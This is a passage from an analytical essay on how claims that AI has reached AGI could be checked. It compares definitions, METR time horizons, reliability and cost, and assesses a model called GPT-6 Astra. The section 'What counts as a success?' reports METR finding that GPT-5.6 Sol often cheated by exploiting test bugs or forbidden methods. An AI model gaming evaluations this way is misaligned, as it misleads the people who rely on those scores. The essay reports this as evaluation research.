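|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance (a composite of popular claims) | partial | low | low | low | low | AGI, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Economic substitution (OpenAI's charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | undecided without evidence from work |
| Levels of capability (Morris and colleagues) | partial | high | high | partial | partial | not yet |
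| Human ability profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | high | high | partial | high | partial | not AGI |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | high | high | partial | high | partial | not AGI |
| No single definition | low | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | declines to answer |

The claim passes only under the task-performance family, whose example has the lowest scores of the five. The verdicts differ because "a well-educated adult" can be read in two ways, not because the evidence differs. A system might have to beat that adult on many individual tasks, or match them across the whole range of abilities. GPT-5, which Hendrycks and colleagues gave full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, could meet the first standard but not the second.

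The verdicts in the table rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025. The verdict for efficient learning relies on the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest results, which later systems have far exceeded. The finding that the verdict depends on the family still holds.

Some of the ratings are also open to dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition scores high on testability because it draws on a century of standardised testing. But different evaluators may reach different totals, so another scorer might well choose "partial". The composite claim in the top row scores low partly because Aguilera Briones assembled it from loose popular wording. Chen and colleagues defended a more careful version in *Nature* and stated that general intelligence doesn't require setting one's own goals, so their version should score high on autonomy rather than low.

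Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the scoring rules and did all the scoring, and he concedes that the exercise shows only that the framework is coherent and plausible. He also admits that the five questions reflect a view of what adjudication needs, but replies that readers can at least see that view and argue with it. No one has yet tested the framework independently. A simple test would be to give several people the same definitions and rules and compare their ratings. Two people choosing at random among three levels would agree a third of the time, so agreement would have to be well above that to mean much.

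Even a definition that did well on all five questions would leave many choices to whoever applied it. Recent measurements show how much difference those choices can make.

### Which humans?

To count as AGI, a system might have to match the median adult, a well-educated adult, an expert or all humans together. These standards differ most visibly on very hard exams. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Google's Gemini 3 scored 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of PhD-level questions from many fields.

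Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an exam covers 50 fields equally, and that an expert answers 90% of the questions in her own field and 5% of the others. She would score just under 7% overall, and someone with no expertise would score 5%. A team with one expert from each field would score 90%. A system that scored 48.4% would score about seven times as high as any one expert and about half as high as the team. It would still score lower than each expert in her own field, so whether it is "as good as an expert" depends on whether the comparison uses the whole exam or only the expert's field.

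Definitions of AGI differ on whom the system should be compared with. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with one adult, while Morris and colleagues compare it with people who have the relevant skill for each task. Probably no single person could meet the second standard, even at the median, because they would have to match surgeons, contract lawyers and Welsh speakers in turn.

The same problem arises in what may be the best-known measurement of AI progress, the "time horizon" published by METR, a research organisation in Berkeley. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete in half of its attempts, where length means the time a human expert needs. The model itself may be much faster. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled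 people, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them. It usually takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours and a fourth gives up, the task counts as two hours long.

These people are experts in the field but new to the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and warns that someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker. If an insider needed one hour for work that takes a newcomer three, a six-hour horizon would shrink to two. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. This is a good reason to doubt the absolute number of hours, but it matters less for comparisons between models, because METR uses the same human times for all of them.

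### How reliable does the system have to be?

METR's results also depend on how often a model has to succeed. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. The longer figure was a record at the time, while the shorter one was about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Whether the model seemed to be a large advance or almost none therefore depended on the success rate required.

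Both figures come from one curve, which METR fits to the model's successes and failures. With task length *t* in minutes, these two points give roughly:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / 289)^0.585)

Extending the curve shows what stricter requirements would do:

| Required success rate | Time horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 min | METR's estimate |
| 90% | about 7 min | curve extended |
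| 99% | about 7 seconds | curve extended |

The last row is too uncertain to take literally. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. If design mistakes made even 2% of the tasks impossible, a perfect system would appear to miss the 99% standard. But the table does show that saying a system can do tasks that take people five hours is very different from saying it can be trusted with them.

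Even "half the time" is ambiguous. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could tell which tasks were in the reliable third could depend on GPT-5 for those, but would otherwise have to check everything.

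The estimates also have wide margins of error. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the standard for AGI were set at the 50% level, the best estimate would pass a threshold of an eight-hour working day but fail one of a 40-hour week. Both thresholds fall within the interval, so either result would be in doubt. A threshold therefore needs a rule for uncertain results, such as requiring the whole interval to lie above it.

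Long software tasks are difficult, so some failures are unsurprising. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models are reliable at easy things. The Google DeepMind benchmark, released in November 2026, has 544 questions in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

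The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they always succeeded at least once when given four chances at a family. But when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated runs and close variants, the average for these five models fell to 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The least consistent model solved nearly every family at least once, but got fewer than a fifth of them right every time.

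Small error rates add up when a job has many steps. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it would complete a 20-step job without a mistake only about 54% of the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). A model that can detect and correct its own errors would do better.

The benchmark probably overstates how often models fail at simple questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one model in a panel of five got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they wanted failures that would look absurd. They chose these questions in May and June 2026, and Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on them over six months. The remaining errors are also concentrated in visual perception, which was involved in 73% of the wrong answers. The study is therefore good evidence that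 models sometimes fail at questions they can answer, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in everyday use.

To use such a result in a verdict on AGI, an evaluator would also need to know how often people get every picture right, since people miscount mugs too, especially by the fourth picture.

### What counts as a success?

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. It counts as cheating any attempt to score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. METR then had to decide how to score those attempts, and the answer changed the time horizon by a factor of more than 20:

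| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | n/a |

The upper end of the middle interval is nearly six years of full-time work. The interval is wide because excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, so Sol ranks below it or far above it, depending on the scoring rule.

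METR normally counts cheating as failure. That suits someone who wants to know whether a model will do the work as specified. It is less suitable for finding out what the model can do, because a model that cheated may or may not have been able to do the task properly. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. METR did not regard any of the three estimates as robust. It made an open-ended judgement, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

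The grading method also has to be chosen. METR's time-horizon tasks have answers that a computer can check, which keeps the scoring consistent but excludes a lot of ordinary work. A program may pass every check and still be so badly organised that nobody wants to maintain it. In follow-up research, METR found that agents did substantially worse when their work was graded as a whole.

The results also depend on which tasks the evaluator includes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful,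 and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An evaluator who chose only coding tasks would get a much more favourable result than one who chose only tasks that need judgement, even if neither made a mistake.

### Which system, and at what cost?

"GPT-5.6 Sol" could mean the model alone, the model with tools, or a product that also stores notes and calls other programs. Kelly and colleagues used single questions so that their results would describe the model alone. METR tests a model inside software that gives it tools and lets it take many steps, within a limit on time and text. Both approaches are reasonable, but they measure different systems. The difference between such systems can be larger than the difference between two generations of models, as the dispute over the ARC-AGI-3 harness showed.

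A company might also want to count all its models together. If one model reaches the human standard in six domains out of ten and another reaches it in the other four, neither is AGI on a list that requires all ten, but together they cover the list. Whether they should count as one system depends on who or what decides which model does each job. If a program passes each job to the right model and lets one model use what the other has learned, it seems fair to call the combination a system. But part of the intelligence is the employee's if an employee has to choose. Without some condition like this, any large enough collection of narrow programs would qualify, including MIRI's imaginary Kludge AI.

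The verdict can also depend on cost. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more on smaller budgets and the human achieves more on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR used interviews and a model's estimates to calculate that people spend about 16 hours on each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

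Six models then tried to improve on a recent record, with up to $10,000 per run. Their estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The best of these models would therefore be a better choice than a person at $1,000, but a worse one at $10,000. METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and this is only one task. Still, whether a model "outperforms humans" on a given task could depend on the budget.

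*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to test AI systems that act on a user's behalf, notes that existing evaluations don't account for differences in cost between set-ups. The number of attempts also has to be fixed, because a model that needs four tries costs about four times as much as one that needs a single try, and somebody has to recognise which try succeeded.

### What a checkable claim has to state

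Aguilera Briones concludes that a claim to have reached AGI can't be publicly settled until its definition, comparison class, tasks and certification rule are fixed. The measurements above suggest several additions. The examples in this table describe one possible claim, and another claimant could choose differently:

| What to fix | An answer that other people could check |
|---|---|
| Definition | Matches a well-educated adult at mental work done on a computer |
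| System | One named version, with web search and its own notes, and no human help after the instructions |
| Cost | At most $50 and eight hours per task, with one attempt per run |
| Comparison class | 300 adults with a university degree, using the same tools |
| Tasks | 400 unpublished tasks in ten domains, chosen by outsiders before testing |
| Autonomy | Has to plan its own work, but not set its own goals |
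| Reliability | A task counts only if the system succeeds in at least nine runs out of ten, with people's consistency measured too |
| Scoring | Graders don't know who did the work, and cheating counts as failure |
| Combining results | At least the adults' median in every domain, with a retest of any failure |
| Uncertainty | The whole 95% confidence interval has to clear the mark |
| Certification and changes | An outside body announces the result, and new rules apply only to later tests |

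A claimant could fill in every line and still choose a low standard, such as very easy tasks or a 50% success rate. Critics could then object to a particular line and rerun the test with a stricter standard, which they couldn't do if that line were blank.

Mollick's definition of AGI compares the system with most human experts and gives a rough idea of the tasks. It doesn't specify the cost, the reliability or how much help a person may give. The amount of help affects the verdict on the Auden website, because Fable 5.2 needed Mollick to point out its faults. The site might count as a success if the rules allowed an editor to ask for two rounds of changes, as editors often do with human experts, but it would count as a failure if the model had to find its own mistakes.

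## What verdict does each method give on GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within three days two of the industry's best-known executives had linked it to the arrival of AGI. The launch also produced a lot of public evidence, so Astra is a good test case for the different methods.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch briefing, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) takes its title from his closing words. But he left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) notes. When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring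 AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report from The New Stack that Siegler quotes.

Brockman put most weight on Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person does, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Brockman once expected AGI to come in one big moment but now thinks it came in bits and pieces. AGI may well arrive gradually, but that makes it hard to say which model was the first. A few days later, Brockman wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

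Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", congratulated OpenAI on Astra and said that 400,000 more Nvidia chips were on the way. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. That investment gives him a financial reason to make the claim, but doesn't show that the claim is false.

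A bigger problem is that Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, as Kahn reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026). According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), his standard then was an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero. If AGI already existed in March, Astra can't have brought it about in September, unless Huang had changed what he meant by the term.

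AGI Society observes that neither man's statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web disagrees about Brockman, saying he used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". But its own launch-day report attributes that phrase to the company, and even if Brockman had it in mind, it sets no threshold. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) which humans the phrase refers to and what a system has to be smarter at.

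### Astra and the older tests

Since neither man had named a test, AGI Society checked Astra against tests that researchers had proposed since 1950. Its report of 10 September cites evidence from earlier GPT models, rather than a result for Astra, for both Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from its design.

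Results from an earlier model are weak evidence for a verdict on a later one. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, but GPT-4o, from the same company, did worse than ELIZA. Astra would probably pass with suitable instructions, but its mathematics scores don't show that. The Lovelace Test has a different weakness, because it requires an output that the system's developers can't explain. Such an output would have been remarkable when programmers wrote every rule by hand. The developers of large neural networks can't trace most outputs back to their design, so a model might pass with an unremarkable poem.

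The coffee test and the robot college student test both require a body, which Astra doesn't have. A company could connect it to a robot, but the result would apply to Astra and the robot together. Earning a degree also takes years, and Astra had been public for one week when the report came out. Nilsson's employment test would mean trying Astra at a wide range of jobs, and the published benchmarks cover only a small part of that range.

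### OpenAI's own figures

ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI-3 test itself, but much of the other evidence for Astra comes from OpenAI, including all the scores below.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra's score | Definition it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% | Human abilities, but only in mathematics |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | Economic value |
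| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% | Economic value |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work through typed commands | 57.9% | Economic value, mostly in software |
| AutomationBench | Automating a workflow with many steps | 41.4% | Economic value and autonomy |

The mathematics score is the highest in the table, but it would give Astra no advantage over GPT-5 on the Hendrycks list, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics there.

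The other four are relevant to OpenAI's charter, which requires both autonomy and economic performance. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* finds that Astra goes further towards autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, Astra needs about 55 minutes for each task it completes (40 / 0.726) and Sol about 114. That is a large gain in speed, but Astra still fails more than a quarter of the tasks, and someone has to identify the failures.

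These percentages don't show whether Astra outperforms people. Astra's 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam would put it ahead of office workers if they completed half of the tasks, but far behind if they completed nine in ten. The charter also covers nursing, construction and other physical work, which none of these benchmarks measures. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) concludes that the evidence does not show that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and calls it "proto-AGI". He is right about the evidence, though a benchmark can't show that Astra falls short of that standard either.

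Brockman gave a description that is easier to check earlier in 2026, when he thought OpenAI was 70% to 80% of the way to AGI. He told an interviewer that AGI would still be jagged but would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Astra scores 41.4% on AutomationBench, which means it fails more than half of the benchmark. It probably fails less often in an ordinary office, because benchmark designers choose difficult tasks, but its score is hard to reconcile with "almost any".

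### Whose proof is it?

Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians have long wanted to know whether smooth flows in three dimensions always stay smooth. A correct solution would be among the most important mathematical results of this century.

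The proof would tell us very little about whether Astra is AGI, because Astra did not find it. According to AGI Society, OpenAI credits the proof to an internal model more capable than Astra. Astra then formalised and verified it, rewriting the argument in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. That is skilled work, but finding a proof takes a different ability. The proof doesn't count against Astra either, unless Astra tried the problem and failed. When AGI Society published its report, the proof still needed independent scrutiny.

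In August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had found new results on ten open problems. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in computing at the prices it charged for Sol. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument. The results are good evidence about Astra if the released version resembles the internal one.

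Astra's success in mathematics is evidence only about mathematics. In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus accuses enthusiasts of the fallacy of composition, which here means assuming that a system that is great at one kind of thinking must be great at all of them. He adds that mathematics might be a special case, because developers can generate as many problems as they like and check the answers automatically, which they can't do for a military strategy. The argument doesn't show that Astra is bad at anything else, but it means that each of the other abilities needs its own evidence.

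### What the checklists say

Most of the checklists have no official result for Astra, but it would probably fail the Hendrycks list. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, notes that what Astra learns while playing a game is gone when the session ends. If the same is true of its other work, it would lose most or all of the marks for storing memories and could not reach the 100% that the definition requires, even if it had improved in all nine other domains. Its users could give it notes to consult, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept such workarounds.

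Forrester did apply a checklist to Astra, and it is the one that says yes. In August 2025 the firm had defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It expected AGI to come in stages, and now judges that Astra has reached the first, "competent AGI":

- Tool-building: met, because Astra wrote its own Python code libraries to solve unfamiliar games.
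- Self-learning: barely met, because the learning lasts for only one session.
- Collaboration: Forrester calls this "the thin leg". The first stage requires only that a system clarify its goals by talking to the user, which current models do unreliably.

Publishing criteria a year in advance is good practice, and few of the people who have declared AGI did so. But Forrester's first stage is much easier to meet than its definition of AGI. The definition requires a system to act autonomously across domains, whereas a system can reach the first stage by working "within a specific domain under close supervision", so a good specialist tool might qualify. The evidence for the first two criteria also comes from only one benchmark. ARC Prize says it ran Astra in an additional harness that let it execute its own code, so the tool-building may depend on a set-up that most users don't have.

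### How many of the ten tasks are done?

Gary Marcus quickly responded to Huang's post, calling it "an effort at a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He measured Astra against the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage. In August he said he would be surprised if Astra managed five. On launch day he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Three days later he thought Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026), and Business Today gives the same count.

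In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage leave the decision to a panel of judges whom both accept. None of the numbers above is a ruling by such a panel, so the number of tasks that both sides agree are done appears to be zero.

Astra looks closest to passing two of the tasks. One is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it. Astra did something similar in ARC-AGI-3, but commercial video games are far more complex. The other is to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into symbolic form. The bettors suggest testing this on 20 papers from different areas and requiring success on all 20. Astra has formalised its own arguments and the Navier–Stokes proof, so it plainly has much of the skill, but this doesn't show that it could formalise 20 papers chosen by someone else.

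The bet is also about a slightly different question from the one about Astra, namely what AI systems can do by the end of 2027 with perhaps $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. The rules exclude ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring to each task. Brundage could win with a combination of models, and the judges would still have to say how general any one of them was. Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

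### What informed people think

People disagree about whether Astra is AGI, including people inside OpenAI. Within about ten days, Sam Altman said the company was not quite at AGI, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it had come 80% of the way, and Brockman said it had reached AGI. Huxiu's Chinese essay *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026) presents the three answers together.

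The essay argues that this disagreement is a sign that AGI has not arrived, because a real AGI would settle it, but that follows only if everyone uses the same standard. Huang's standard in March could be met by one app that succeeded by luck, while Marcus requires eight of his ten tasks. They would disagree about any system that met Huang's standard but not Marcus's.

The essay is more persuasive on the quality of the favourable evidence. Ethan Mollick, who had early access, got Astra to build a walkable Library of Alexandria with readable scrolls and rival accounts of the library's decline. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user who was changing careers asked for a job-hunting website. The previous model worked for over 13 minutes without asking anything, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the user wanted to join. Both examples are impressive, and the second shows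 the behaviour that Forrester's collaboration criterion requires. But almost all the favourable examples come from OpenAI, its partners or people to whom it gave early access, and they may have picked the best ones.

Outside experts who spoke to journalists were mostly doubtful. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if people didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. That is close to Chollet's criterion, but it is a prediction, and one confirmed example would be stronger evidence. Johnson doesn't think Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by, but that is a reason to give no verdict. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that the evidence wasn't there yet. These few quotations don't show what experts in general think. Chen, Belkin and colleagues, who had called weaker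 models generally intelligent in *Nature*, would presumably say that Astra is AGI.

### The verdicts side by side

In this table, "not tested" means that there is no result for Astra on the full test or list.

| Method | Verdict on Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Not tested | An earlier OpenAI model passed |
| Lovelace Test | Not tested | Only evidence from earlier models |
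| Coffee test, robot college student | Not tested | Astra has no body |
| Nilsson's employment test | Not tested | Benchmarks cover only some computer work |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Met with one harness | 99.9%, or 62.7% with the standard harness |
| Levels of AGI | Not tested | Nobody has compared Astra with skilled adults across most tasks |
| Hendrycks list | Not tested, probably not met | Seems to lack lasting memory |
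| Burnell's ten faculties | Not tested | No profile of any real system |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Not met so far | Marcus estimates one or two; eight needed |
| Forrester's first stage | Barely met | Requires only supervised work in one domain |
| OpenAI's charter | Not tested | No comparison with people across most work |
| Expert opinion | Split | Experts use different standards, or none |

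Only two rows are marked "met". ARC Prize denies that its test can establish AGI, and Forrester's first stage sets a lower bar than most people mean by the term. On this evidence, Huang had no basis for saying flatly that AGI had arrived. The flat claim that Astra is not AGI has better support, but it depends on accepting a demanding list of criteria, such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues, and on a score that nobody has measured yet.

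The later models don't change any row. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Mollick's "almost" was about an Anthropic model. Some of the gaps would take little work to fill. A Turing test needs volunteers and five-minute chats, and a few evaluators could score Astra on the Hendrycks list using the published task descriptions. Burnell and colleagues' profile would take much more work because it needs a large human sample.

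## Is the question malformed without agreed dimensions of comparison?

All the methods so far assume that it makes sense to ask whether a system is AGI. Some critics deny this, arguing that minds differ in too many ways for anyone to say that one is smarter than another, that AGI has no sharp boundary and so no moment of arrival, or that choosing which abilities to count is a value judgement that no experiment can settle. People often treat these objections as one, but they need different answers, and some undermine a yes-or-no verdict more than others.

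### Can anyone rank minds?

Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept in an essay against the idea of superhuman AI. He thinks people wrongly picture intelligence as a ladder, with small animals near the bottom and geniuses near the top. If intelligence were a ladder, we should be able to rank a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. Nobody has evidence for any such ranking, because animals are good at different things. A squirrel, he says, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in most other ways. Machines are uneven in the same way; a calculator, for example, beats everyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else.

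Kelly's point has an exact form. Suppose people have agreed on *n* abilities and on how to score each of them, so that mind A has the scores a₁ to aₙ and mind B has b₁ to bₙ. Then A beats B outright if

aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every ability *i*, and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one.

Mathematicians call this a partial order. As in an ordinary ranking, if A beats B outright and B beats C outright, then A beats C. But a partial order leaves some pairs unranked, such as the two systems compared earlier, one with a very weak domain and the other fairly good at everything. Which of them is ahead depends on how someone weights the domains.

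As the list of abilities grows, most pairs of minds become unranked because neither mind is better at every ability. If ten abilities are unrelated and we pick two minds at random, the chance that one is better at all ten is about 0.2% (2 × 0.5^10).

"Smarter than humans" still has a meaning, though. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses the example of a baseball centre fielder, who has to run, throw, and hit both accurately and hard. Every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the job than the post's author, because they are better at every part of it. A machine that surpassed people at every mental ability would be smarter than people in the same sense, however those abilities were weighted.

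Kelly doubts that anyone can build such a machine. He argues that a mind can't be the best at everything, because improving one ability means giving up some of another. But a system can make many compromises and still beat us at everything if our own abilities are far below what is possible. A modern phone is a compromise between a camera, an organiser and a music player, yet it easily outperforms the 1998 digital version of each.

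Most definitions of AGI set a fixed human standard for each ability in a list, such as the median adult's performance on each of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, so they don't require a ranking of all minds. Even a system with a very uneven profile can be judged this way, because it fails if it falls below the median on any one faculty. The lack of a complete ranking is therefore a good objection to a single score, but not to a verdict that requires every ability to meet the standard.

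Even a comparison that uses weights may not need exact ones. Suppose a system scores 95, 90 and 40 on three abilities, and a person scores 70 on each. The system has the higher weighted average as long as the third ability gets less than 40% of the weight, whatever the weights of the other two. Two people who give the third ability 10% and 35% will therefore agree that the system is ahead.

A commenter on the Princeton post raises a better objection. We know roughly which skills a centre fielder needs, the commenter says, but do we know which abilities intelligence requires? If a system must match people at every ability on a list, adding an ability can only make it harder to qualify as AGI. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of matching people at any given ability, and that these chances are independent. It would match people at all ten abilities on a list about 60% of the time, and at all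 100 on a longer list about 0.6% of the time. A critic who may keep adding abilities can nearly always avoid calling a system AGI, so somebody has to decide when the list is complete.

### Are people general?

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, went further on a podcast in December 2025, saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that the term really means human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. As an example, he said that "we suck" at chess because our memories are too small to search through many possible moves.

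*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, develops the argument. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but it is not hard to write a program that plays far better, so he is good at chess only by human standards. We think of ourselves as general because we don't notice the problems we can't solve. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed, such as seeing and walking, so these feel easy to us even though engineers have found them very hard to reproduce.

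The paper supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every problem. For example, a program might be given the first two digits of a string of three 0s and 1s and have to guess the third. Whatever rule it follows, it will be right about exactly four of the eight possible strings. It can do better than half only if some strings come up more often than others and its rule suits the common ones. Similarly, a brain that learns well in our world must be badly suited to many other imaginable worlds.

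Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he described the human brain as approximating a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He argued that a system with such a design can, in theory, learn anything computable. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

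The appeal to Turing machines is weak. A home computer from 1982 is an approximate Turing machine too, and given unlimited memory and time it could run any of today's language models, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. Hassabis might reply that the home computer can't learn. It could with a learning program, but then the ability to learn is what matters, and the theory of Turing machines can't be used to work out how well people learn. Goldfeder and colleagues answer, fairly, that with finite memory, time and attention people can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems.

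Hassabis's 747 example is more convincing. People designed the aircraft even though aircraft design played no part in human evolution, so the abilities we evolved reach far beyond their original uses. That is roughly what people mean when they call human intelligence general. The word doesn't imply being able to do everything, just as a general practitioner isn't expected to perform heart transplants.

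LeCun's argument is therefore mostly an objection to the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues reject Hendrycks and colleagues' definition as "Not Consistent" because, they argue, human cognition isn't general in any meaningful way. But an evaluator could still find out whether a system matches a well-educated adult in ten domains, and the result would be the same if the definition had another name. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that the name of a field's goal matters, because it might lead researchers to imitate people when machines could do useful things that no person can. That may be a good reason for researchers to choose a different goal, but it doesn't show that the question about AGI has no answer.

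They propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important that we do and can also do tasks that we can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. Somebody still has to decide which tasks are important, so the new goal also requires agreement on what to compare.

### Comparing one capacity at a time

Another answer is to stop talking about intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers does this in *The Singularity* (2010), where he analyses I. J. Good's argument that a machine more intelligent than people could design a still more intelligent one, and so on, until machines were far beyond us. Chalmers shows that the argument can be made without a measure of intelligence that applies to both people and machines, although it seems to need one. He accepts that there may be no such measure.

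He replaces intelligence with specific capacities that we can compare between systems. A system with more of one capacity, G, has to be able to create systems with more still. We also have to be able to create a system with more G than we have. Finally, some capacity H that we care about has to increase when G increases enough. G might be skill at programming, and H might be some kind of reasoning. If each generation of systems had 10% more G than the one before, 49 generations would multiply it by more than 100 (1.1^49 ≈ 107), and H would rise too. Critics can dispute the 10%, or deny that programming skill brings better reasoning, but these are disputes about facts, and critics couldn't dismiss the argument just by saying that intelligence has many dimensions.

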